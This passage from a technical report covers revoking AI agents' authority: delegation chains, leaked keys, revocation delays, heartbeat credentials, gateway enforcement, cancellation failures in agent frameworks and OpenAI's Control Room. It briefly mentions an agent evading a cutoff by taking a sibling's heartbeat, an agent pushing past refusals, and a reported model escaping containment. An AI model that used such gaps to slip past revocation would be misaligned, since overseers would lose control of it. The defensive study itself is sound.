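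These are the agents that lose all authority in the cut. The freight example has no such agents, because the returns department's agent still sponsors the freight agent and, through it, the customs agent.

A company that tries to stop every agent working under the one it cut off can also stop too few, if its records cover only its own agents. If the freight agent had passed some work to a carrier's booking agent, the manufacturer might not find that agent, which could keep acting on authority that nobody grants it any more.

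Liu and colleagues compared these rules on 25 test cases built with LangGraph, a framework for assembling agents into workflows, and ran each case 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one sponsor. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 links, one at a time. Stopping everything below the link was right for 35.7% of withdrawals. Staying within one organisation's records was right for 49.0%, and fell short in all 880 withdrawals where the cut should have crossed into another organisation. In the 320 withdrawals where the agent had another valid sponsor, VERA always left it running, while stopping everything below the link always shut it down.

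The comparison uses VERA's rule to define the right answer, so no other rule can really beat it. The more useful finding is how often the simpler rules give a different answer, but the researchers designed the workflows they tested, so the rates in real companies could be quite different.

Cutting several links at once can leave an agent running if a program considers each withdrawal separately. If the manufacturer withdraws both the assistant's and the returns agent's permission to use the freight agent, the freight agent should stop. But the program will check each withdrawal as if the other permission were still in place, and so leave the freight agent running. In randomly generated networks, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 combinations. People are most likely to withdraw several permissions together in an emergency, so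 a cutoff system should work out their joint effect.

An agent with a second sponsor should keep running only if the withdrawn permission was the problem. If someone has hijacked the freight agent, the company should disable the agent itself, even if the returns department still trusts it. Liu and colleagues accept that broader cutoffs suit cases such as a stolen key. When nobody yet knows whether the agent or the permission is at fault, it is probably better to suspend the agent and accept the disruption to the returns department.

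VERA also assumes that one valid sponsor is enough. A company whose payment agent needs approval from two managers would need a different formula, because losing either approval should stop the agent. VERA does not send revocations to the services that must act on them.

Processing a revocation takes little computing time. For a network of 2,000 agents, working out which to stop took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. A service does this work when a revocation arrives, not on every request. The larger burden is that every organisation has to sign each permission it grants and keep a signed list of the permissions its agents have accepted.

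A different design makes sub-agents stop without anyone having to find them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, under which a sub-agent loses its authority within a limited time if its parent stops sending proof of being active. Even a harmless crash of the parent would presumably stop its sub-agents. The paper also notes that most delegation systems track a permission or a workflow, and are less suited to agents that modify themselves. If an agent replaces itself, splits into copies or goes back to an earlier version, someone has to decide which of the resulting agents a revocation covers.

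### Keys that owners have lost track of

A company can't tell its agents apart by key if it doesn't know where its keys are. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for working credentials that anyone could copy from the page. They covered 14 services, including AWS, Stripe and OpenAI, and tested each candidate by sending the service a harmless request. They found 1,748 that worked. Judging by older copies of the same pages, the keys had been public for an average of 12 months, and in some cases for five years.

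The researchers emailed the owners. Seventy replied, and 39 of them hadn't known about the exposure. Within two weeks the number of publicly visible keys fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only about 26%. Deleting a key from a web page doesn't disable it, and copies remain in caches and archives. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked.

Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners didn't revoke their keys because they used one key for several purposes, which made revoking it too disruptive. The most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, perhaps because they build the same key into more of their systems. An outside supplier's script put a single key on many websites, accounting for 3,752 of the exposures. Anyone revoking that key would first have to find out what it does on all those sites.

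This is decent evidence that many owners lack an accurate inventory of their keys, although the 39 are a small group who chose to reply, and around 14 respondents said they had known about the problem. One admitted that it "regrettably remained unaddressed". An inventory would not have helped that owner much without someone responsible for acting on it.

The 12-month average estimates how long leaked keys had been public, not how long they kept working. The researchers tested validity only during the study. For earlier dates, they matched a key's first 15 characters against old copies of the page, which shows that a matching string was public but not that the service would have accepted it. They also left out keys that no longer worked when tested, so the average excludes keys whose owners had acted quickly.

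### More surveillance and more credentials to manage

Separate identities raise privacy concerns. A model provider sees one customer when 1,000 agents share a key, but if every agent and task has its own identity and the token also names the employee, the provider can see from its logs who asked for what and when. Sorting users by nationality is even more intrusive. *The Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), a newsletter analysis, warns that providers may have to collect passports or citizenship documents, which they would then have to protect. Safeguards on the model itself can also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A company that has lost track of ten keys may also struggle to manage 1,000.

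A service can tell agents apart without knowing whom they work for. The manufacturer could give the assistant a random number and tell the steel supplier only that number. The supplier could then refuse agent 4471 without learning anything about Maria, and the manufacturer would keep the record linking the number to her. A new number for each task would make it harder for the supplier to build up a history. Separate identities require more credentials, but software can issue tokens that expire within the hour, as Anthropic's temporary ones do by default. These tokens don't need manual cleanup, and a leaked copy soon stops working.

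Random numbers help much less when a cutoff depends on facts about people. Agent 4471's number can't show whether Maria is American. A trusted outside body could check her passport once and vouch only for her citizenship, so that this body sees the document but the model provider doesn't. R Street Institute points out that even then, nothing in the June directive stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

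If an agent's number changed with every task, a banned agent could return unrecognised. But a permanent number attached to one person's assistant may soon identify that person almost as well as a name. The manufacturer could look up the owner after a complaint, though the supplier would have to trust the manufacturer to do so.

Automation doesn't remove all the management work either. A program that collects temporary tokens needs its own proof of identity to get them, and a thief who can use that proof can collect tokens too. Someone must also still be responsible for each agent. A company with limited staff could start by giving separate identities to the agents that can spend money or change records, and leave those that only read public web pages on a shared key.

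## How long a revocation takes to reach every service

Once the purchasing assistant has its own identity, an administrator can revoke that identity in a few seconds. But the stock database, the bank and the steel supplier each keep accepting the assistant's credential until the revocation reaches them, so the revocation delay depends on which of them it reaches last.

A service can find out in five main ways:

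| How the service finds out | Longest delay while the network works | When the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the issuer on every request | One query, plus the life of any stored answer | It has to allow or refuse every agent |
| It downloads a list of revoked credentials | Until it next updates its copy, which can take days | It can keep using its old copy until that expires |
| It checks only the token's expiry time | The token's lifetime | The delay stays the same, but no agent can renew its token |
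| The issuer sends it a notice | However long delivery and installation take | It accepts the token until the token expires |
| It checks for a recent signed message from the agent's parent | About 40 seconds with typical settings | The delay stays the same, but healthy agents may stop too |

To compare these delays, suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 10 actions a minute. Every extra minute of delay then lets through up to 10,000 more actions.

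### Asking the issuer each time

A service that checks with the issuer on every request will refuse the agent's first action after the revocation. Firefox used to check websites' certificates this way, and Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that these checks delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

The 1,000 agents would add about 167 queries a second, which is modest for one company. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites across the internet, handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak.

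Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider a service that follows a delegation chain upwards and checks whether each grant has been revoked. Revoking any grant then stops every agent below it, but each link adds time to the check. They think live checks are worth the wait in most cases, because a token that a service can validate entirely offline is extremely hard to revoke.

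*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a compromise that stores the issuer's response for five seconds. The broker is a program that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems, so the agents don't need any. An agent submits a signed approval for one specific change, which the broker checks before making the change. Every five seconds, the broker fetches the current revocation number from a central service, and it rejects any approval with an older number.

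After He and Yu raised the number, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing every request. The average is about as expected, since a revocation falls on average halfway through the five-second cycle. In 5.2 seconds, the 1,000 agents could take about 870 more actions. When the researchers simulated a lost connection to the central service, the broker failed closed as soon as its stored answer expired.

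Raising the number is fast but imprecise, because the same number covers every approval. Agents that have done nothing wrong also lose their approvals and have to apply again. Raising the number doesn't affect temporary cloud credentials that the broker has already obtained. On AWS, these credentials last at least 900 seconds, so even with the shortest lifetime, a stolen copy could work for up to 15 minutes, though only for the kind of change it covers.

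### Downloading a list

A certificate authority's list of revoked certificates includes the date by which the next list will appear. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, examines a list that Let's Encrypt issued on 22 April 2026, with the next update due by 1 May. A program that downloaded the list on the day it was issued could keep relying on it for nine days, even if Let's Encrypt revoked more certificates in the meantime.

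If every service that the 1,000 agents use relied on a nine-day-old list, the agents could take about 130 million actions after a revocation. Services can update far more often than every nine days. But a long-lived list helps when the network fails, because a service with a valid copy can keep serving everyone else.

A server may keep using an old revocation list after the new one has been downloaded. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that automatically revokes the certificate of a misbehaving device on a network. Its login server read the list into memory only when it started. The researchers found that reloading the server's settings left the old list in place, so the server would still accept a revoked certificate. The system had to restart the server after each update.

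### Waiting for tokens to expire

The company could also stop renewing its agents' tokens and wait for the existing ones to expire, without telling the services anything.

Suppose N agents each take r actions a minute, their tokens last L minutes, and the ages of the tokens are spread evenly from zero to L. The average token then has half its life left, so the expected number of actions after renewal stops is:

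N × r × L/2

After the company stops renewing 60-minute tokens, the 1,000 agents can still take an average of 300,000 actions before their tokens expire (1,000 agents × 10 actions per minute × an average of 30 minutes left). With five-minute tokens, a lifetime that Subramanian and Sengupta suggest, they can take 25,000. The worst case is twice as high for either lifetime, because every agent might have renewed its token just before renewals stopped.

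The formula assumes that agents keep working at the same pace and that nobody revokes their tokens early. Agents take more of the actions near the start because most tokens still work then. With 60-minute tokens, they would take about 131,000 of the 300,000 actions in the first 15 minutes and 225,000 in the first half hour. If the company also plans to ask its bank to block the agents, it should call within minutes.

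A network failure doesn't lengthen this delay, but the shorter the tokens' lifetime, the sooner it stops healthy agents too.

### Sending services a notice

When an issuer revokes a credential, it can send services a signed notice instead of waiting for them to check whether the credential is still valid. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, covers two delivery methods. With *push* delivery, the issuer sends the notice to a receiver, a program that accepts notices for one or more services. With *poll* delivery, the receiver collects any waiting notices.

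A pushed notice can take effect quickly, but push delivery alone doesn't guarantee a maximum delay. If the notice never arrives, the service will keep accepting the agent's token until it expires. Pushed notices are therefore safer when combined with short-lived tokens.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, simulated ten ways of sending a revocation to 1,000 gateways, the checkpoints between agents and their tools. They blocked the direct route to a fifth of the gateways, so push delivery alone reached only 80%. When gateways could also get missed notices from one another and from a shared log, all of them received the revocation, and each let through an average of 0.9 calls it should have refused. When gateways relied only on reading a log every ten seconds, all of them still received it, but each let through about 50 such calls.

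The backup routes require extra messages. When the researchers blocked half of the direct routes, the combined design sent 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 they set in advance. These were simplified models, so the results are a better guide to the trade-offs than to how any real product would perform.

### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, works out how quickly the heartbeat design cuts off sub-agents once their parent stops. The process goes as follows:

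1. At a fixed interval, for example every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures, using a stored copy of the parent's public key.
4. The service compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

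To cut off the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent. Nothing has to reach the sub-agents or the services. Deochake proves that the delay has an upper limit:

Wz ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Wz is the longest time a sub-agent can keep getting requests accepted after its parent loses authority. Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. The sum includes Δh because services count a heartbeat's age in whole intervals.

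Suppose a parent agent sends heartbeats every 10 seconds and services accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old. If the parent sends one at noon and the operator stops the parent a moment later, services with accurate clocks will refuse its sub-agents from 40 seconds past noon. If all 1,000 agents were sub-agents of that parent, they could take at most about 6,700 more actions. With these settings, Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds.

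In a test with five agents running on a language model, Deochake stopped the parent and let the agents keep running. With one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens would have stayed valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and none after that.

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction in the delay by comparing two worst cases, 40 seconds with heartbeats and the full 3,600 seconds of a one-hour token. On average, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left, while a sub-agent with the latest heartbeat has about 35 seconds, so the average reduction is closer to 50-fold. Compared with five-minute tokens, the worst-case reduction is only 7.5-fold. A service that queries the issuer on every request would be faster still, as long as its connection works. The main advantage of heartbeats is that the 40-second limit also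 holds for services that have lost contact with the issuer.

The proof assumes that clocks agree closely, because a service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow could accept requests for 70 seconds. It also assumes that each service has the parent's public key before it loses contact, and that the parent's signing key stays secret. Deochake recommends keeping the signing key in secure hardware that can use it without revealing it.

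If someone steals a parent's private key, they can forge heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator stops the real parent. The only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting the parent's public key, but an offline service can't receive that message. A parent that the operator can't stop would cause the same problem, since it could keep signing heartbeats.

The design is also weaker at cutting off a single sub-agent. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent while its siblings keep running. But in the published algorithm, every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, with nothing to identify the recipient, so the excluded sub-agent could get a copy from a sibling and continue. This method might be good enough for a faulty agent, but not for one trying to evade the cutoff.

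Services can't tell a parent that someone has stopped from one whose heartbeats aren't getting through, so a 40-second interruption can also stop healthy agents. Occasional losses matter much less. When Deochake simulated losing 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests.

### Why delivery does not prove enforcement

A company can have proof that every notice arrived while some of its agents are still at work. To find out where a revocation can get stuck, Liu, Yu and Zhang divide the process into six stages:

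- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's system puts a signed notice in a queue.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway that might accept the credential installs the block and sends back a receipt.
- **C5:** None of the agent's forbidden actions takes effect during a set observation period.

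They count a revocation as complete only when the company has evidence of C0, C4 and C5. The stages in between show progress but don't prove that anything has stopped, so a company that monitors only C0 to C3 can't tell whether a cutoff succeeded. Similarly, if a shop manager signs for a recall notice and files it without telling the cashiers, head office has the same paperwork as it would if the cashiers had stopped selling the product.

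The researchers tested this on 16 cloud machines. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers that each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. Two more ran Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, and its database. Another two ran the file and database services that the agents acted on. The last two sent the agents' calls and created the fault. The researchers used a fixed set of 225 calls, of which 112 wrote files and 113 wrote database records.

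Each of the 30 rounds had a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In every phase, the researchers ended a login session at Keycloak, which sent a signed revocation to both receivers. The researchers then made all 225 calls. During the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked the second receiver from contacting its four gateways and left everything else working.

The second receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways never received them. Those gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. In the normal and recovery phases, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers repeated the whole experiment on a second set of 16 machines and got identical results. They also found the same failure with different gateway software on a single machine.

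The 112 calls that went through were 49.78% of the 225 total because the researchers had assigned half of the gateways to the second receiver and then cut off all four of those gateways. If the fault had cut off only two of them, 56 calls, or about 25%, would have gone through. The percentage therefore doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The repeated rounds are strong evidence that the broken link caused the failure, but they don't show how often such links break in real companies.

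Adding a second delivery route may not fix this. In another test, a gateway kept allowing calls until its receiver polled Keycloak, and then refused them all. But polling couldn't recover a pushed notice that a receiver had already acknowledged, because Keycloak had marked it as delivered. A better system would keep trying to deliver the notice until the gateways themselves confirmed the block.

The calls in these tests were fixed in advance, but a real agent can react when a service refuses it. The researchers therefore gave ten file and database tasks to an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They ran each task four times, twice with a working revocation and twice with the fault, and revoked the agent's access after its first tool call each time.

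When the revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls across the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. With the fault, the agent made 344 further calls. The gateways allowed all of them, and the agent made 145 changes to files or the database.

The two totals don't measure a failure rate either, because the agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them. In four of the 20 runs with the fault, the agent changed nothing. It completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, although the researchers had deliberately cut off its access in a third of them. A more capable agent might do more damage with the access it kept, or try harder to get around a refusal.

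Receipts from the gateways are better evidence than delivery, but they can also be misleading. The researchers tested three rules for deciding when a revocation is complete on eight scenarios. The rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver stored it was wrong in seven. The rule that waited for every gateway's receipt was wrong in five, sometimes because a forbidden action still took effect. The full rule was right in all eight, but the researchers wrote both the rule and the scenarios.

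Even the full rule covers only the gateways that the company has registered, so a forgotten gateway could keep accepting the credential without affecting the verdict. A company should keep a list of its enforcement points and ask each vendor which of the six stages it means by "revoked".

### How web browsers have handled revocation

These experiments can't show how often revocation fails in everyday use, but web browsers provide a long record of how software treats revoked certificates.

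*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. When a browser couldn't find out whether a website's own certificate was still valid, it usually accepted the certificate. Only recent versions of Internet Explorer warned the user or refused to connect. None of the mobile browsers in the test checked for revocation. Chrome's built-in list of revoked certificates covered only 0.35% of revocations.

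Browser makers had a reason to fail open: users would probably blame the browser if it refused to load a website because a certificate authority's server was down. But when a browser fails open, an attacker on the user's wireless network can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. Chrome largely gave up live checks in 2012, according to APNIC. A decade after the measurement by Liu, Tome and colleagues, *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes most browsers as proceeding when a live check gets no answer.

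Certificate authorities have since begun to abandon live checks. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes that the industry body for certificate authorities and browser makers made support for them optional two years earlier. Let's Encrypt turned off its service on 6 August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, since each check showed Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Google Trust Services postponed ending its own service until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to its customer notice *October 2025* (2025).

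Firefox now checks for revoked certificates mainly against a list stored in the browser. Mozilla compressed the full set of revocations from public certificate logs into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, and Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours. Mozilla turned the list on for all desktop users in version 137. It planned to switch off live checks in version 142 for certificates that confirm only who controls a web address. The list reached Android in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025).

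An attacker can't defeat a revocation list stored in the browser just by blocking a query when the user visits a website. But the delay is longer than with a live query, because a new revocation may take up to 12 hours to reach Firefox after Mozilla adds it to the list. Stored lists can also be incomplete. In August 2025, Chrome's daily list contained only about 1% of the four million revocations then in force.

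Switching from one revocation method to another can also leave a period when revoked credentials still work. A user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates. New certificates no longer supported live checks, and the stored list didn't seem to be blocking the revoked ones yet. A company that replaces its revocation system should keep the old one running until it has tested the new one with a revoked credential.

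Revocations are harder to distribute to browsers than to most services that deal with agents. A browser maker has to reach every user's device, whereas the manufacturer may need to reach only a few dozen services and can put its requirements into their contracts. But like browsers, those services have an incentive to fail open, because a supplier that refuses every agent during an outage loses orders.

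## Checking that the agent's work has stopped

Work that an agent started earlier can continue even after every service has received a revocation. Suppose the purchasing assistant orders far too much steel, and at 10:05 it reserves the money and leaves a message in the payment company's queue. At 10:15 the manufacturer discovers the excess order. An administrator revokes the assistant's token, its program exits, and the payment company acknowledges a request to cancel the payment. Every dashboard shows success, but at 10:30 a program at the payment company picks up the message and pays the supplier.

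Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a case like this to show that all three signals can be accurate while the agent's work goes on. The revoked token can't start anything new, but the payment company checked it only when the message arrived. The exit shows only that one program on one machine has ended. The acknowledgement shows that the payment company received the request, which may have arrived too late. In the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, a cancellation request doesn't guarantee that the underlying work will stop.

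### What can outlive a token

An action *commits* when it no longer needs anyone's permission to go ahead. Until then, a service can refuse the action only if it checks permission again. The table lists the main things to look for after revoking a token.

| What may remain | Why it can continue | Evidence that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A queued job or message | The queue has already accepted it | A record of how each job ended, and a block on the program that processes the queue |
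| A timer or automatic retry | It starts work later without the agent | Proof that it is off and that no job it started is still open |
| A reservation of money or goods | The service may complete it without checking the token | Confirmation that the service released it or will refuse to complete it |
| A credential issued earlier | It is separate from the revoked token | Revocation or expiry at every service that accepts it |
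| A task passed to another agent | That agent may have passed it on again | The final state of the task and of everything it started |
| An operation a provider has committed | It needs no further permission | None, because only a separate action can reverse it |

A queue can also cause trouble when someone restores access. In an incident at OpenAI, a safety mechanism had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. No agent was involved, but a suspended purchasing assistant could leave a similar backlog. Someone should inspect the queue before re-enabling the assistant.

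### Retiring one source of authority

Zhu and Wang propose a way to prove that nothing can still act on authority the operator has withdrawn. They call the original source of authority a *root*. In the steel case, the root is the purchasing department's permission for the assistant to buy parts. *Root-scoped quiescence* means that no job, credential or message can use the old permission to commit another action. The procedure goes as follows:

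1. A central record retires the current version of the permission. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue credentials or delegate authority.
2. Every service that can commit an action installs a barrier at the point where it makes its final decision. The barrier refuses anything that still relies on the retired version.
3. Each service lists the relevant actions it accepted before its barrier was in place, and signs a receipt for each one.
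4. The operator accounts for every message that was travelling between services.
5. A separate program checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

The first step alone would not have stopped the steel payment, because the message was already in the queue. If the payment company had installed its barrier at 10:16, it would have refused the payment at 10:30. A payment at 10:15:30, after the manufacturer withdrew permission but before the barrier was in place, would still have gone through. The procedure allows for that gap, but the payment company would have to produce a receipt, so the manufacturer would know that the money had gone.

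Each service compares requests only with its own barrier, so the payment company's clock doesn't have to agree with the manufacturer's. The payment company's log shows whether a request came before or after its barrier.

The fourth step is needed because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while work remains. The manufacturer's server might check its outgoing queue just before sending a message, and the payment company might check its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for it: a known destination accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals would be less reliable because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

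### A worker shared by two departments

In Zhu and Wang's main example, a remote worker acts for two independent sources of authority, and the operator wants to retire only one. For example, the program that pays for steel might also refund customers for the returns department.

Shutting down the program would stop the steel payment, but it would also stop customers' refunds. If the manufacturer left the program running because the returns department still trusts it, the steel payment could go through under that department's permission, which never covered buying steel.

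The solution is to record which permission each job relies on, as well as which agents may run. The refunds continue because they rely on the returns department's permission. The steel payment relies on the purchasing department's permission, so the barrier blocks it.

If either department's permission is enough for a job and one is withdrawn, the job can switch to the other. The switch requires a fresh authorisation decision and produces a receipt, and the job can't change or expand what it does. If a job needs both permissions, withdrawing either one ends it.

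Like VERA, this method spares agents that have another valid sponsor, but it also accounts for the work they accepted before the cut.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The checking program can return three verdicts. *Stopped* means every listed service has its barrier, every relevant job has an acceptable ending and every message is accounted for. *Not stopped* means the program has proof of a remaining problem, such as an open job or a message still in transit. *Cannot tell* means evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but nobody has found live work.

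Known live work takes priority over missing evidence. If one supplier doesn't answer and another reports an open order, the verdict is "not stopped".

A timeout must never count as "stopped". If the payment company hasn't answered after ten minutes, it may have cancelled the payment, or it may have lost its connection with the payment still in its queue. The manufacturer can't tell which happened, even if it waits another ten minutes. It can, however, rely on an enforced expiry, such as a rule that the payment company's system won't process a message after 10:20, if it has good evidence that the rule works and the clock is accurate.

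The drawback of this strictness is that the verdict can stay at "cannot tell" indefinitely if a supplier never reconnects or cannot report its unfinished jobs. The manufacturer may have to isolate that supplier, or ask its bank to block payments to the supplier, and carry on with the rest of its business. It can reasonably accept the remaining risk, but it should not tell its managers that the work has stopped.

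Even after a verdict of "stopped", other work may continue under other permissions, and anything committed before a barrier was in place is not automatically reversed.

### What the 17 test cases show

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the procedure and tested it on 17 cases, each with an expected result. In the most useful comparison, a separate process on the same computer scheduled an action before the controller tried to stop it:

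- In both cases with only a cancellation, the process acknowledged it and the action went through anyway.
- In the one case where the controller retired the permission but installed no barrier, the action also went through.
- In both cases with a retired permission and a barrier, the barrier refused the action.

The action was already scheduled in all five cases, so the outcome is good evidence that the barrier worked. The barrier also worked in one case after a restart and in another where a program had started with outdated records.

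Some of the other cases tested the verdicts. For example, two cases with missing evidence correctly ended in "cannot tell". All 17 cases matched their expected results. A second program, which shared no code with the first, gave the same results for all 17 and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

These results are much weaker evidence than a field trial. The researchers chose the cases and decided what should happen in each, so the perfect score of 17 out of 17 shows that the program follows its design in situations they anticipated. The test made no network requests and moved no money. In a real company, someone may have forgotten about a queue, a supplier may be unable to install a barrier, or a service may report that it has finished when it hasn't. The test didn't measure how often such problems occur.

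The broader safety claim depends on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete and that the barriers work. For a company using dozens of outside suppliers, getting a complete list is probably harder than running the checking program.

### Cancellation in six agent frameworks

An agent's own software can also report a stop too early. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small workflows without a language model so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. Each workflow recorded when its action took effect, and Khan checked whether this was after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

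Whether a tool stopped often depended on how it ran. An *async* tool regularly returns control to the framework, which may then be able to stop it. A tool on a *worker thread* runs separately within the same program, so the framework can stop waiting for it while the tool keeps running.

| Framework | After a cancellation | After a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late action from a worker thread, none from an async tool | Late action |
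| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action from a worker thread | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action from a worker thread, none from an async tool | Late action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action from a worker thread, none from an async tool | No late action from an async tool; the framework rejects timeouts on other tools |
| CrewAI | Late action | The caller waits past the deadline, and the action takes effect before the error appears |
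| LangGraph.js | Late action, even from an async tool | Late action |

Each of the six frameworks had at least one setup in which an action took effect after the framework reported a cancellation. Four let an action take effect after a deadline. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

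Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments. This is strong evidence that these failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice. Khan also found two public reports of cancellation failures from other users. One described a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. LlamaIndex had passed Khan's timeout test, so a framework that passes one small test may still fail in a different setup.

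Switching to a more robust system doesn't necessarily solve this. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which keeps a durable record of long-running work so it can recover after a crash. A task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, but the same task without progress reports completed its action after the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so developers can plan for it, but an operator who sees only the word "cancelled" may not know which type of task was running.

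### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve each action before a tool performs it. To request approval, the tool sends the gate an identifier for the run and another for the action. Once an operator cancels a run at the gate, the gate refuses every later request from that run, so a worker thread that is still going can continue its calculations but can't perform the actions it requests.

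The gate blocked the late actions in all six frameworks, and Khan didn't have to change the frameworks' own code. The gate also fixed a related fault, in which an action goes ahead while the agent should be waiting for a person's approval. In tests with four language models on tasks chosen to trigger this fault, the fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs without the gate and in none of 1,200 with it.

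In a small test on 20 simulated customer-service tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median added delay of about one millisecond. The code that connects a tool to the gate is about 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it could take much longer than writing it.

The gate works only if every action passes through it. If the manufacturer forgets to connect the payment tool to the gate, that tool can keep sending payments after a cancellation. Khan therefore tested operating-system restrictions that let tools connect only to the gate over the network. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which is inconvenient but much safer. Tools can also act by writing shared files or passing data to another program on the same machine, so those routes need their own restrictions.

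SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. In the steel case, it would probably have released the assistant's message at 10:05, ten minutes before anyone noticed the problem. Cancelling the run at 10:15 would prevent further messages, but the payment at 10:30 would still go ahead unless the payment company blocked it. A company therefore needs both a gate for actions its agent hasn't taken yet and barriers at outside services to stop work those services have already accepted.

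### Stopping the model itself

OpenAI has built a central system that stops research jobs by blocking further model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers model training, evaluation and data processing, and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the same limit.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room works. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stored permission answers can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it fails closed, refusing all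 the jobs it covers.

This is a strong way to prevent new decisions, because it doesn't require a list of every service the agent can reach. But the 35 seconds start when someone or something orders the halt, so they don't include the time taken to notice a problem. During those 35 seconds, the 1,000 agents in the earlier comparison could take about 5,800 more actions. The limit applies to OpenAI's research systems, and its public services use a separate arrangement.

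Companies should test controls for stopping agents before they need them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported that an OpenAI kill switch failed in September.

Halting the model does not stop work it has already sent to other systems. If the purchasing assistant's model stopped at 10:15, the payment company would still have the message in its queue. An operator who can halt the model should do that first and then look for unfinished work elsewhere.

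### Evidence to hold before reporting a stop

Before reporting that the purchasing assistant's work has stopped, the manufacturer should have:

- The time of the order to stop, the exact permission it withdrew, and a failed attempt to get a new token under that permission.
- A list of every service, queue, timer and sub-agent that could still use the old permission, with the name of the person who checked that it is complete.
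- Proof that the assistant's program and its sub-agents have ended on the machines where they ran, and that they can't switch to a backup model.
- A receipt from each enforcement point showing when its block took effect (stage C4 in the earlier list), and a test request that it refused.
- The revocation or expiry of every credential that the assistant obtained or passed on.
- The recorded ending of every queued job, reservation and message in transit.
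- The new authorisation for any shared work that will continue.
- Logs from an observation period in which no forbidden action took effect (stage C5), long enough to include the next run of any timer or retry.
- The name of every service that hasn't answered, and of the person pursuing it. While this list has any entries, the manufacturer should report "cannot tell", or "not stopped" if it knows of live work.
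- A list of every action that committed before the blocks took effect, including its time, its recipient and whether anyone can reverse it. The supplier may agree to refund the steel payment, but nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential price list. Each reversible action needs a person with working credentials to reverse it, because the assistant can no longer cancel its own orders.

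## What expired certificates show about side effects

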